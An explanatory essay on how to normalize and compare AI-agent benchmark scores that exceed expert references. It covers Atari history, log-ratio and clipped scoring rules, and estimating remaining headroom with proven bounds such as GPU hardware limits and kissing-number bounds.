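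A large contest awards more than ten gold medals, so unless the chosen gold-medal solution came first, other human teams had already beaten it. Even the winning solution is only the best that anyone submitted before the deadline, and a better one may be possible.

The mistake is clearer in the combinatorial problems, where the reference comes from a heuristic such as simulated annealing, a method that finds good solutions without proving them optimal. OPT-BENCH notes that its references differ from the true optima that industrial solvers find. Better solutions may therefore already be available, even though the reference is labeled an upper bound.

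OPT-BENCH also has a "lower bound", the result an agent gets from independent attempts without memory of earlier ones, but agents can do worse than this. With 20 steps and full feedback, the small model Qwen2.5-7B beat its own memoryless attempts on only 6 of the 20 machine-learning tasks. Both bounds are comparison points, since an agent can do better or worse than either.

The labels caused little trouble in OPT-BENCH's own results because every model's average stayed below 1. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest on the machine-learning tasks, at 0.65, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking reached about 0.79 on the combinatorial ones. But a reader who mistakes the expert's result for the best possible one will read 0.65 as 65% of all possible improvement. If the optimum is twice as far from the starting solution as the expert's result, 0.65 is only about a third of the possible improvement. Once stronger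 agents arrive, an evaluator who makes the same mistake may cap their scores at 1 or treat a legitimate 1.1 as an error.

The 0.65 figure also reflects the agents' resource limits as well as their skill. Agents in OPT-BENCH had four processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and up to 20 steps on the machine-learning tasks. Those limits keep the experiment affordable and are the same for all models, but they put the agents at a disadvantage to gold-medal teams.

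### What happened with Atari games

Researchers who train AI to play video games went through this sequence years earlier. In 2015, the AI laboratory DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. The games award points on very different scales, so DeepMind normalized them with the linear formula. Random play was the baseline, and the reference was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN reached more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 games.

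On some games DQN scored far higher than the tester. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, random play averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalized score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7)/(31.8 − 1.7), or about 13.3. But DQN was still well below the best human players, who had scored 864, the most the game allows. With 864 as the reference, its normalized score falls to 0.46.

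By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the human tester's scores on all 57 games in what had become the standard set. Those scores could no longer be used to find games where the best agent was worse than people, although it was still worse than the best human players on many games.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde had already proposed a stronger reference in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). They kept random play at 0 but put the human world record at 1. By that standard, agents described as superhuman were far below the human record on most games. They also removed the usual limit on game length, because many records come from sessions lasting hours and an agent stopped after 30 minutes cannot match them.

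A tester's average comes from one person with a known amount of practice, playing under controlled conditions. A world record is the best result from an unknown number of players, some of whom spent years on one game. The record is therefore better for judging whether agents have passed the best humans, but worse for comparing an agent with a competent person who has just learned the game. Replacing the tester's average with the record lowered DQN's normalized score from 13.3 to 0.46, even though DQN's play had not changed.

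### Interpreting a score above 1

If the measurement is sound, a score above 1 means the agent's result on this task was better than the reference. Whether the agent also beat most experts, or the best of them, depends on how the reference compares with the experts' results. On RE-Bench, a score above 1 meant doing better than roughly three-quarters of the eight-hour attempts. In the example with five experts, Agent A passed the median but beat only three of them.

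The amount above 1 is harder to interpret. A score of 1.2 means the agent's improvement was 20% larger than the reference's, in the units of the raw score. It doesn't mean the agent is 20% more skilled or close to the optimum. Agent C's score of 1.23 is nearly the highest possible on the time scale, but a program that ran in a hundredth of a second would still be 200 times as fast as C's.

Beating experts at one task is also limited evidence that a model can do their jobs, which include deciding what to optimize and noticing when a measurement is wrong. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI trends. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Optimization benchmarks leave out much of the work in such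 jobs because they supply the goal, the starting program and the test.

### Paying for human references

The main argument for human references is that people understand them. A reader who has never seen the task can interpret "as good as an expert's eight hours of work" but not a loss of 1.47. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considers comparison with expert working time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive, though Cotra works at METR, which developed that measure. Human attempts also help test the task itself. If several good engineers misread the instructions or find nothing to improve, the designers learn that before they blame an agent for the same failure.

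The cost grows quickly with the length of the task. RE-Bench's 71 attempts at seven tasks took up to 568 hours of expert time. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that is up to $56,800, not counting hardware or building the tasks. If ten experts each spent 40 hours on a task, that task alone would need 400 hours. METR researcher Thomas Kwa wrote in a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that good tasks were very expensive to make, that METR had already spent more than $150,000, and that it had created as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

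People with the right skills are also scarce, especially for specialized work such as writing GPU kernels, and they can usually earn more elsewhere, so evaluators resort to estimates. In January 2026, METR's collection contained 31 tasks that it expected to take a person at least eight hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Measured human data is thus scarcest on the long tasks that matter most for comparing strong agents.

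More human attempts would not help once agents beat all of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that its original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and that the newest models by then failed few of them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a width Cotra attributes to a nearly saturated task set. This is less of a problem for an optimization task with an uncapped score. The human result still sets the scale and faster programs still score higher, but it is already clear that agents outperform the people they are compared with.

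A human result can also serve as the baseline instead of the reference. OpenRSI, a group that launched a benchmark of AI model development in 2026, has agents start from an influential project's published recipe and scores them against it. Reusing the recipe requires no extra human work. Paying ten experts to repeat the benchmark's runs would be infeasible, since some use more than 18,000 hours of NVIDIA H100 processor time. However, with this baseline, an agent that only matches the experts has made no progress, and no human result remains to define a score of 1.

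## Scoring results above the reference

Once agents regularly beat the expert, the part of the scale above 1 matters most. Scoring rules that give similar scores to an agent slightly worse than the expert can differ by a factor of ten on an agent that is much better. The table applies six rules to the three agents from the running example and to an imaginary program that finishes in a tenth of a second.

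| Rule | A: 25 s | B: 10 s | C: 2 s | Imaginary: 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at the reference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear in running time, capped at 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear in running time | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Linear in speed | 0.75 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 249.75 |
| Log-ratio | 0.86 | 1.43 | 2.43 | 4.29 |
| Log-ratio, clipped at 3 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 2.43 | 3 |

A clipped score has an upper limit, like a capped one, but the limit is above the reference. All six rules rank the programs in the same order, apart from ties. The choice of rule matters when someone interprets the size of a lead or averages scores across tasks.

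### Pass marks and caps

Pass/fail scoring is easy to explain, but it discards all differences between results on the same side of the pass mark. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents design algorithms for training AI models, rejects it because of the information lost below the mark. On most of its tasks, most submissions fail to beat the baseline, and an agent learning from pass/fail scores can't tell which failure came closest. A capped linear score solves that problem, since A gets 0.94 for nearly matching the expert, but it still gives B and C the same score.

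Raising the pass mark delays the point at which a model passes every task. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents eight hours each to speed up 32 scientific programs. Each agent produced a correct program on at least 26 of the tasks, so correctness alone hardly separated them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made all 32 programs at least 1.25 times as fast, so no later model could beat its score if the pass mark were 1.25. Raising the pass mark to 2 reduces Sonnet's passes to 23 and leaves nine tasks on which later models could do better.

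Designers who limit scores usually do it to keep extreme values from distorting an average. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on choosing the settings for training a model, scores the baseline as 0 and a published result as 1. When the two results are close, a small improvement can produce a huge score, so the benchmark limits each task's score before averaging. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same kind of scale to compare versions of an AI model during development, but keeps scores below 0 and above 1. Developers need the scores above 1 to see whether the newest version has overtaken the target.

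### Linear scores far above the reference

The limit of 1.25 on the time scale comes from the expert's fivefold speedup. In general, if the reference is S times as fast as the baseline, the highest possible score is S/(S − 1). This limit is 2 for a reference that doubles the baseline's speed, but only 1.05 for one that is 21 times as fast. A score that is linear in running time therefore has less room to show how far an agent surpasses the reference when the reference is faster.

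Liu and colleagues wrote a fast solver for a task that involves solving large systems of equations, and timed it against one agent's program in three rounds. Their solver was about 21 times as fast as the original program, and the agent's was about 26 times as fast. Using each program's median result, the agent scores 1.01 if we measure time, 1.24 if we measure speed, and 1.07 if we use the log-ratio. A reader who saw only the 1.01 would probably call it a tie, although the agent's program was at least 19% faster in every round.

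Their main score needs no expert. It is the share of the original running time that the agent saved, which is the linear formula with zero seconds in place of the expert's time. A, B and C would get 0.75, 0.90 and 0.98. Scores again crowd together near the top. On the equation-solving task, GPT-6 Astra saved 97% of the time, a speedup of roughly 33x, and the best agent saved 99%, a speedup of 89x.

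The speed scale has the opposite fault, because C already scores 12.25 and only physical limits cap the score. An agent that repeated C's success on one task out of ten and changed nothing on the other nine would average 1.23, beating an agent that matched the expert on all ten. Measured by time, the first agent would average 0.12.

Both scales are arithmetically correct. Each step on the first is a fixed number of seconds, and each step on the second is a fixed number of runs per hour.

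### Deriving the log-ratio score

The logarithm removes the choice between time and speed. Its justification comes from economics, where price comparisons have the same problem. In *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980) compare two goods that cost 200 and 250 Finnish marks. The second is 25% more expensive than the first, but the first is only 20% cheaper than the second. Percentage changes also don't add, since two successive rises of 5% make a rise of 10.25%. They found that only the logarithm avoids both problems.

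C(x, y) denotes the size of a change from x to y. It should be 0 when nothing changes and increase continuously with y. Two further conditions narrow the choice of C the most.

The first is independence from units. Multiplying both values by the same positive number a, as when seconds become milliseconds, should make no difference:

$$C(ax,ay)=C(x,y)$$

Since this holds for every a, we can choose a = 1/x. Then C(x, y) = C(1, y/x), so the size of the change depends only on the ratio y/x. We write it as H(y/x).

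The second condition is that successive changes add up. Rewriting the original program as the expert did makes it 5 times as fast, and going from the expert's version to B's makes it twice as fast again. Together the two steps make it 10 times as fast, so the measure should satisfy H(10) = H(5) + H(2). For any two ratios p and q,

$$H(pq)=H(p)+H(q)$$

This is a form of Cauchy's functional equation. To solve it, write each ratio as a power of e and let g(u) = H(e<sup>u</sup>). Multiplying ratios means adding exponents, so the equation becomes

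$$g(u+v)=g(u)+g(v)$$

Setting v = u gives g(2u) = 2g(u), and repeating the step gives g(nu) = n·g(u) for any whole number n. Fractions follow: two halves make a whole, so g(1/2) must be half of g(1), and g(m/n) must be m/n times g(1). Because g is continuous, it can't jump away from this line between the fractions. Hence g(u) = cu for some constant c, and

$$H(p)=c\log p$$

Tornqvist and colleagues fix the constant by requiring that the measure agree with ordinary percentages for very small changes, which makes c equal to 1 with natural logarithms. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) restates the result and builds a broader family of measures around it. A score doesn't need this last step, because dividing the agent's gain by the reference's gain cancels c:

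$$\text{log-ratio score}=\frac{\log(x/b)}{\log(r/b)}$$

B made the program 10 times as fast and the expert made it 5 times as fast, so B scores log 10/log 5, or 1.43. A score of 2 requires applying the expert's fivefold speedup twice, which makes the program 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as the original and cuts its run time to 4 seconds. C's program is 5 times as fast as B's, so C scores 1 point higher than B.

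Requiring independence from units rules out fewer formulas for scores than it does for prices. The linear score is already free of units, because seconds cancel when we divide one saving by another. So are scores that use the square of the running time, its square root or any other fixed power. Speed is proportional to running time to the power −1, so replacing time with speed reverses the sign of the power and changes the score. The logarithm is the exception, because log(1/x) = −log x and the minus sign cancels between numerator and denominator. The log-ratio score is therefore the same whether we measure seconds per run or runs per hour, and whether we measure the side of a cube or its volume.

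That is a good reason to prefer it, but a weaker one when somebody can say whether time or speed is the right quantity. The derivation also doesn't cover the other end of the scale, where a program slower than the original gets a negative log-ratio score. The designer has to decide whether to keep that score or raise it to 0.

### Quantities the logarithm cannot handle

Ratios make sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as time, mass or cost. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) illustrates this with temperature. A rise from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is the same as a rise from 2 to 3, but 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1, because the Celsius zero is a convention. Many contest scores also have an arbitrary zero, and some can be negative, in which case the logarithm is undefined.

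If we add a constant to make all the raw scores positive, the log-ratio score depends on that constant, and there is no basis in the task for choosing one constant over another. Suppose a baseline scores −50 points, the reference 0 and an agent 50. On a linear scale the agent scores 2. Its log-ratio score is 1.58 if we add 100 to all three raw scores and 1.95 if we add 1,000.

Sometimes a related quantity does have a true zero. *OR-License* (2026), a benchmark of planning and resource-allocation problems, includes two tasks in which agents try to earn a return, which can be negative. It adds 1 to the return to get the final value of each unit of money invested. A value of 0.90 means a tenth of the money was lost, and a value of 0 means all of it was. The 1 represents the money originally invested, so it isn't arbitrary. OR-License scores the ratio to the expert's value rather than the logarithm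 of that ratio, but both require a positive scale.

Accuracy is awkward for a different reason, since zero accuracy and zero error are both meaningful. If a baseline classifier gets 80% of cases right, an expert's gets 90% and an agent's gets 99%, the agent scores 1.81 using ratios of the accuracies and 4.32 using ratios of the error rates (20%, 10% and 1%). With logarithms, time and speed give the same score because one is the reciprocal of the other. But an error rate is 1 minus the accuracy, so the designer still has to choose which to use.

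A similar question arises with language models, whose prediction error is often reported as perplexity or as its logarithm, called the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. On one task in *AI4AI-Bench*, a submission could reduce perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. That covers 71% of the distance to perfect prediction when measured by perplexity, but 30% when measured by loss, which falls from 3.98 to 2.79. *AI4AI-Bench* treats 30% as the correct figure, and the loss is the better choice of raw score because training reduces it directly and it adds up across words. But applying the log-ratio formula to the loss means taking the logarithm of a logarithm, which gives yet another score.

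### Are equal ratios equal achievements?

The log-ratio score counts each halving of the running time as the same gain, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that one halving often doesn't take the same skill as another. In one program, a code change by itself made the program only 1.01 times as fast. The same change, which took the agent the same work, made it 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place.

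The differences between tasks are just as large. In an earlier round of Accelerate Bench with 12 agents, every agent cut the running time of a program that generates text with a language model by at least 85%, which is more than a sixfold speedup. On seven other programs, no agent reached a speedup of even 1.25.

Dividing by the reference's gain corrects for some of this. If an expert also finds it easy to make a program ten times as fast, a tenfold speedup scores only 1. But the correction depends on the expert's skill, and it covers only the range from the baseline to the reference. It can't show whether the next fivefold speedup is harder than the first, and there are no human results past the reference to check against. Hansen and colleagues avoid the question by fixing a target and counting how many candidate solutions an algorithm tries before reaching it. They argue that this count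 is the only available measure with a general quantitative meaning.

A precise measurement of performance also needn't be a precise measurement of ability. Lewis points out that someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast, but footballing ability isn't proportional to running speed, even though faster players tend to be better. Similarly, C's lead of 1.0 over B on the log scale needn't be proportional to the difference in their ability.

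The value of a speedup follows yet another scale, which depends on how the program is used. Cutting a program from 100 seconds to 20 and cutting it from 10 to 2 are equal gains on a log scale, but the first saves 80 seconds per run and the second saves 8. If a company runs the program once a night to produce a report, the seconds saved matter, and a score linear in time reflects the value better. If the program runs a service with more waiting customers than it can handle, the number of runs per hour matters, and C's program is worth ten times the expert's.

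People are bad at converting speedups into time saved. *Cognitive bias and attitude distortion of a priority decision* describes the time-saving bias, in which people overestimate the time gained by speeding up something that is already fast. In one test of a related bias, people choose which of two production lines to upgrade, where each line makes 10,000 units. The investment would raise the slower line from 30 to 40 units an hour, or the faster one from 70 to 110. The faster line gains more both in units per hour and as a ratio, but upgrading the slower line saves 83 hours of production, compared with 52 for the faster one. Readers of a leaderboard of speedups can make the same mistake, as can readers who take a log-ratio score for a measure of time saved.

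### Keeping one large gain from dominating

Logarithms shrink large gains but don't cap them, so a few tasks can still largely determine an average. Liu and colleagues rescored 384 runs from the earlier round with seven rules: the share of time saved, the logarithm of the speedup, and five versions of that logarithm capped at speedups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If every task contributed equally, the text-generation program and the equation solver would together supply 6% of total credit.

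| Rule | Share of all credit from those two tasks |
|---|---|
| Share of time saved | 22.1% |
| Logarithm, no limit | 38.4% |
| Logarithm, limit at 2 | 15.7% |
| Logarithm, limit at 8 | 29.4% |
| Logarithm, limit at 32 | 36.9% |

GPT-6 Astra came first under six of the seven rules. Hy4-Preview came first under the unlimited logarithm. It was made by Tencent, whose researchers also built the benchmark. The leader also depends on the scoring rule in the newer round, which had 16 agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of the running time on average, compared with 59.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus was slightly ahead on the geometric mean of the speedups, 3.94 to 3.83, which ranks agents in the same order as the average logarithm. Opus led on this measure even though its provider's safety system had stopped three of its runs, which counted as failures. Opus had larger gains where it succeeded,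 while Sonnet's were spread more evenly, and there is no way to derive which of those profiles is better.

Dong and colleagues propose a log-ratio score with limits at both ends. Invalid submissions and valid ones worse than the baseline get 0, and nothing gets more than 3:

$$s=G\cdot\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(x/b)}{\log(r/b)}\right)\right)$$

G is the gate, which is 1 for a valid submission and 0 otherwise. They report the share of submissions that pass the gate, then the average of s, so that readers can tell a slow program from a broken one. In the running example, a score of 3 means a speedup of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, or a running time of 0.8 seconds, and any faster program also scores 3.

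Clipping scores at 3 leaves plenty of room above a strong reference while limiting how much one extraordinary result, or one undetected exploit, can add to an average. Repeated scores of 3 are also a warning sign. They mean that agents keep achieving at least three times the expert's gain, and the most likely explanation is that the expert's solution was poor. There is no mathematical reason to choose exactly 3, and a limit of 2 or 4 would serve the same purposes but balance them differently.

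Clipping doesn't make scores reliable on a task whose reference barely improves on the baseline. In the earlier round of Accelerate Bench, the largest speedup that any of the 12 agents achieved on one program, a fluid simulator, was 1.002. With that result as the reference, a speedup of 1.05 would score 24 before clipping. Clipping would reduce this to the maximum score of 3, but a speedup of 1.006 would also score 3. That speedup is within the timing noise that Liu and colleagues measured on unchanged programs, so an agent could get the maximum score by luck. Dong and colleagues therefore exclude tasks on which the reference's gain falls short of a margin that the designer sets in advance. They also ask for references close to the best known solution.

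Another option is to let credit flatten gradually. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) tests agents on problems where they can only propose a solution and see its score. The reference is a standard numerical optimizer that gets the same number of trials. If z is the linear normalized score, an agent that falls between the baseline and the reference gets 0.6z, and one that beats the reference gets

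$$1-0.4\,e^{-1.5(z-1)}$$

The two pieces meet at 0.6 with the same slope, so incentives don't change suddenly at the reference. A better result always scores higher, and no result can reach 1. In theory, this satisfies both the people who want scores to separate results above the reference and those who want an upper limit.

It has the same weaknesses as the linear score inside it. If we measure time in the running example, B gets 0.67 and C gets 0.71, and even a program that took no time at all would get only 0.73. If we measure speed, B gets 0.94 and C gets 0.99999998, so a program twice as fast as C's would look identical in any table. Using the log-ratio score for z gives a more useful spread, with 0.79 for B and 0.95 for C. The 0.6 is also a convention, so a reader who sees 0.67 can't tell that the agent beat the reference without knowing the formula.

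### Rescoring existing benchmarks

Dong and colleagues tested whether benchmarks that seem saturated still contain information about which agent is best. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. They claim that much of the saturation comes from reducing each run to a pass or a fail, and that the tasks can still separate the leading agents.

To compare scoring rules, they count tiers, which are groups of agents that a statistical test cannot tell apart. The test compares two agents on the same tasks. It repeatedly draws a new set of tasks from the original, with some tasks repeated and others left out, and checks whether the same agent stays ahead. Ten agents make 45 pairs. With the usual 5% error rate, about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten agents were equally good, so each comparison needs stronger evidence when there are many of them.

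If two agents pass the same tasks, their difference is 0 on every task and resampling can't separate them. Graded scores may show a consistent lead, but they may also vary so much from task to task that the lead can't be detected, so finer scoring doesn't guarantee more tiers. More tiers also don't prove that a rule measures the right thing, because an irrelevant rule, such as ranking agents by the length of their programs, might produce many tiers too.

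ALE-Bench, which uses programming contest tasks with no known best answer, provides the clearest result. In 47.8% of the runs, the agent beat the median human contestant. A pass mark at the median therefore gives nearly half of the runs the same passing score and puts the top ten agents into a single tier. Graded credit separates the same ten agents into three tiers, using the same tasks and submissions.

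Raising the pass mark didn't solve the problem. When Dong and colleagues set it at the contest winner's result, 89% of the earlier models scored zero. The higher mark separated some of the strongest models but almost none of the older ones, so it is useless for tracking progress over several years. The evidence for this comes mainly from ALE-Bench, and Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the dates. AlgoTune, a benchmark of speeding up numerical programs, shows the same pattern only weakly.

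Elsewhere the gains were smaller or absent. On AlgoTune and SWE-fficiency, the clipped score produced at least as many tiers among the top ten as the original rule. On MLE-bench it produced one fewer. Dong and colleagues note that MLE-bench's medal rule isn't yet saturated, so there was less lost information to recover. Kaggle's metrics also often lack a natural zero, so the log-ratio can't be used for them in those cases. Extra credit didn't help on METR's tasks either. The evidence supports graded scoring where many agents already exceed the pass mark, but gives little reason to expect a benefit before then.

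Their analysis of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software, concerns a different weakness of pass/fail scores. Neighboring agents in the top ten differ by less than the error in the benchmark's tests. Correcting those errors changed the order of neighboring agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes would. The estimate of this error assumes a stricter set of tests is correct, and simulation can only put an upper limit on how often those tests wrongly fail a good fix. The analysis makes a good case against trusting small leads on that leaderboard, but it isn't evidence for the log-ratio score, because a bug fix usually has no running time or weight to grade.

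The Terminal-Bench experiment is closer to the open-ended case. Dong and colleagues ran three models again, rather than rescoring old logs, and recorded the quantities that the tests measure and then discard, which took only one or two extra lines of code per task. All three models passed the portfolio calculation, but the median speedup was 10.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 for the other two, so Opus 5's gain was nine times theirs on a log scale.

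The separation between the tied models was borderline across all the re-run tasks combined, because each model had only three trials. The gap on the portfolio task is real, but it is not evidence of a typical gap between models that pass the same tests. More trials could settle whether the tied models differ across the re-run tasks with little effort, because the quantities are now easy to record.

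In the re-run, agents' scores hit the clipping limit of 3 on four of the tasks often enough for Dong and colleagues to conclude that the reference was too weak and needed replacing.

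## Estimating the headroom that remains

C's log-ratio score of 2.43 measures how far it surpassed the expert, but not the headroom, which is how much faster a program could still be. Nobody can measure headroom exactly without knowing the optimum, but a proven lower bound on running time limits it. Suppose somebody proves that no program can do this job in less than 1 second. C's program takes 2 seconds, so the optimum is between 1 and 2 seconds, and no later agent can more than double C's speed.

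### Measuring the gap

Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling, has two standard formulas for the distance between a result x and the best possible one. The optimality gap compares x with a bound d:

$$\text{optimality gap}=\frac{|x-d|}{|x|}$$

C's gap is (2 − 1)/2, or 50%, and B's is 90%. Some software divides by the bound of 1 instead, which makes C's gap 100%, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without its formula.

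The primal gap compares x with the optimum x*. When nobody knows the optimum, the best known result takes its place:

$$\text{primal gap}=\frac{|x-x^*|}{\max(|x|,|x^*|)}$$

By convention, the gap is 0 if both values are 0, and 1 if one is positive and the other negative. With C's 2 seconds as the best known result, B's primal gap is 80% and C's is 0. The 0 means only that nobody has beaten C. A new program that took 1.25 seconds would raise C's primal gap to 37.5%, even though C's program had not changed.

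Together, the formulas put B's true gap between 80% and 90% and C's between 0% and 50%. The range is wider for C, the better agent, which is unfortunate because people most want to know how much headroom the best agent has.

A benchmark can also use the bound as the top of its scale and score an agent by the fraction of the gap it closes between the reference and the bound.

| Result | Seconds | Gap closed, linear scale | Gap closed, log scale |
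|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's version | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Agent B | 10 | 53% | 23% |
| Agent C | 2 | 95% | 77% |
| Program at the bound | 1 | 100% | 100% |

At 95%, C looks almost finished, even though another program might be twice as fast. On the log scale, that last doubling counts for 23%, the same as B's doubling of the expert's speed.

The log scale is also more sensitive to a poor bound. If the best provable bound were 0.1 seconds, C's share would fall from 95% to 90% on the linear scale, but from 77% to 43% on the log scale. A bound of 0 seconds needs no proof and still gives usable figures on the linear scale, but it makes the log scale useless because a running time can halve forever without reaching 0.

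### Where bounds come from

Many bounds come from relaxation, which means dropping some of the problem's rules. Suppose a van can carry 10 kilograms, and three boxes weigh 6, 5 and 4 kilograms and are worth $60, $45 and $32. The best load is the first box with the third, worth $92. If we could cut boxes up, the van could take the first box and four-fifths of the second, worth $96. The relaxed rules still permit every load of whole boxes, so no load of whole boxes can be worth more than $96. With three boxes we can try every load and see that this bound is $4 too high, but with three thousand we might know only that the optimum lies between our best load and the bound.

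Duality gives the same bound by putting a price on the scarce resource. If each kilogram of capacity costs $9, the first box earns $6 after paying for its space, the second breaks even and the third loses $4. No load can earn more than $6 after this charge, and the van's whole capacity costs $90, so no load is worth more than $96. Anyone can check this in a minute, however long it took to find the right price. A price of $8 gives a valid but slightly looser bound of $97.

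Mathematicians can sometimes prove how far a relaxation's optimum can be from the true one. In one family of problems, every variable must be +1 or −1, and the relaxation replaces these numbers with arrows of length 1 that can point in any direction. The Grothendieck constant is the largest factor by which the relaxed optimum can exceed the true one. In *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, Meka and colleagues (2026) worked with an AI research system and proved that the constant lies between about 1.714 and 1.782. A bound from this relaxation can therefore be about 71% too high, but never more than about 78%.

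Other bounds come from counting, like the argument about the distances on a Golomb ruler, or from eliminating every smaller possibility by computer. *Climbing the SkyLadder* (Ganesh, 2026) describes an AI agent's work on the minimum size of Kochen-Specker sets, collections of directions in space used in the foundations of quantum mechanics. Two earlier searches, each using about 12,000 processor-hours, had shown that such a set needs at least 24 directions. The agent found a faster way to organize the search and raised the bound to 25 on a laptop. Separate programs, themselves proved correct, checked the certificates for this result. An agent can thus reduce the estimated headroom without improving any solution.

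Sometimes the proven bound equals the record, so no headroom remains. In 1979, Walter Trump packed 11 squares of side 1 into a larger square of side 3.8771. The Squares Project's *11 Unit Squares in a Square* now lists that packing as proved optimal, which means there had been no headroom since 1979, though nobody could be sure of that until the proof.

### Hardware limits on GPU kernels

For a GPU kernel, the chip itself supplies a bound. Lin and colleagues call their minimum time for each SOL-ExecBench task the "speed of light" and calculate it as

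$$T_{\text{SOL}}=\max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

The formula takes the larger of the calculation time and the data-transfer time instead of adding them, because a chip can calculate and move data simultaneously. One task moves about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the minimum time for the task.

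*AccelOpt* (2025) uses a similar formula for Trainium chips, with separate terms for matrix multiplication and other arithmetic because different parts of the chip handle them. The formula counts each input and output once, but real kernels may have to load the same data repeatedly because the chip's fast memory can't hold everything. The resulting minimum can therefore be well below anything achievable. Lin and colleagues' software can account for the size of the fast memory, which brings the bound closer to what a kernel can reach.

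Their score gives a kernel that matches the reference 0.5 and one that reaches the hardware minimum 1. If T<sub>b</sub> is the reference's time and T<sub>k</sub> the kernel's, the score is

$$S=\frac{T_b-T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k-T_{\text{SOL}})+(T_b-T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

In the running example, with the expert's version as the reference, A would score 0.44, B 0.68 and C 0.95. The kernels that Lin and colleagues' own agents wrote had a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing 63% of the gap. When a reference comes close to the hardware minimum, Lin and colleagues treat the task as solved and stop evaluating new submissions.

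The limit used to measure headroom has to be set by the task, not by the submitted program. *CUDABench* (2026) divides a kernel's speed by the highest speed the chip allows for that particular kernel. On one GPU, an optimized kernel ran at 295 billion operations a second and scored 78.6%, while the original ran at 115 billion and scored 0.4%. The speed rose 2.6-fold, but the score rose nearly 200-fold. The scores imply a limit of about 376 billion operations a second for the optimized kernel and very roughly 29,000 billion for the original, so much of the apparent progress came from the lower limit. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) avoids this by calculating one limit for each problem and giving it a version number, so that later readers know which limit was used for a score.

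Even a limit fixed for the task can depend on an assumption about the algorithm. Lin and colleagues count the operations in the PyTorch program that defines the task, but a different algorithm may need fewer. For example, the ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n<sup>3</sup> operations, while Strassen's 1969 method takes about n<sup>2.81</sup>. If the operation count sets the limit, an agent that finds such an algorithm could legitimately beat the "speed of light".

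Closing a large gap in one kernel may also speed up the whole system very little. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured where seven AI workloads spend their time. Transformers, the design behind most language models, spend 80% to 86% of their running time in two kinds of highly tuned library routine. Better kernels for the rest could realistically speed up the whole model by only about 1%. In recommendation systems, agents could work on 58% of the running time, so eliminating all of it would make the system at most 2.4 times as fast.

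### A loose bound in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement has 604 spheres and the proved upper bound is 868, according to the updated table in *Improved Kissing Numbers in Seventeen Through Twenty-One Dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024).

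Upper bounds like this one come from a form of duality. Mark the points where the outer spheres touch the central one, and draw an arrow of length 1 from the center to each point. Two outer spheres avoid overlapping exactly when the cosine t of the angle between their arrows is at most 1/2. In eight dimensions, a proof uses the polynomial

$$f(t)=(t+1)\left(t+\tfrac12\right)^2t^2\left(t-\tfrac12\right)$$

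For every allowed t, from −1 to 1/2, f(t) is zero or negative. Now add up f(t) over all pairs of N points, including each point paired with itself. A point paired with itself has t = 1 and contributes 2.25, and no other pair contributes anything positive, so the total is at most 2.25N. This polynomial also belongs to a family for which the total can't be less than N<sup>2</sup> times the polynomial's average over the sphere, which is 0.009375. Hence

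$$0.009375\,N^2\le 2.25\,N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le 240$$

In eight dimensions, mathematicians have proved that at most 240 equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, and they know an arrangement of 240, so 240 is the optimum. *Mathematical programming bounds for kissing numbers* describes Delsarte's general method for proving such bounds, which uses linear programming to look for the polynomial that gives the lowest bound. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a stronger version that also uses constraints on triples of points. In 11 dimensions, neither method has brought the bound down to the largest number of spheres anyone has arranged.

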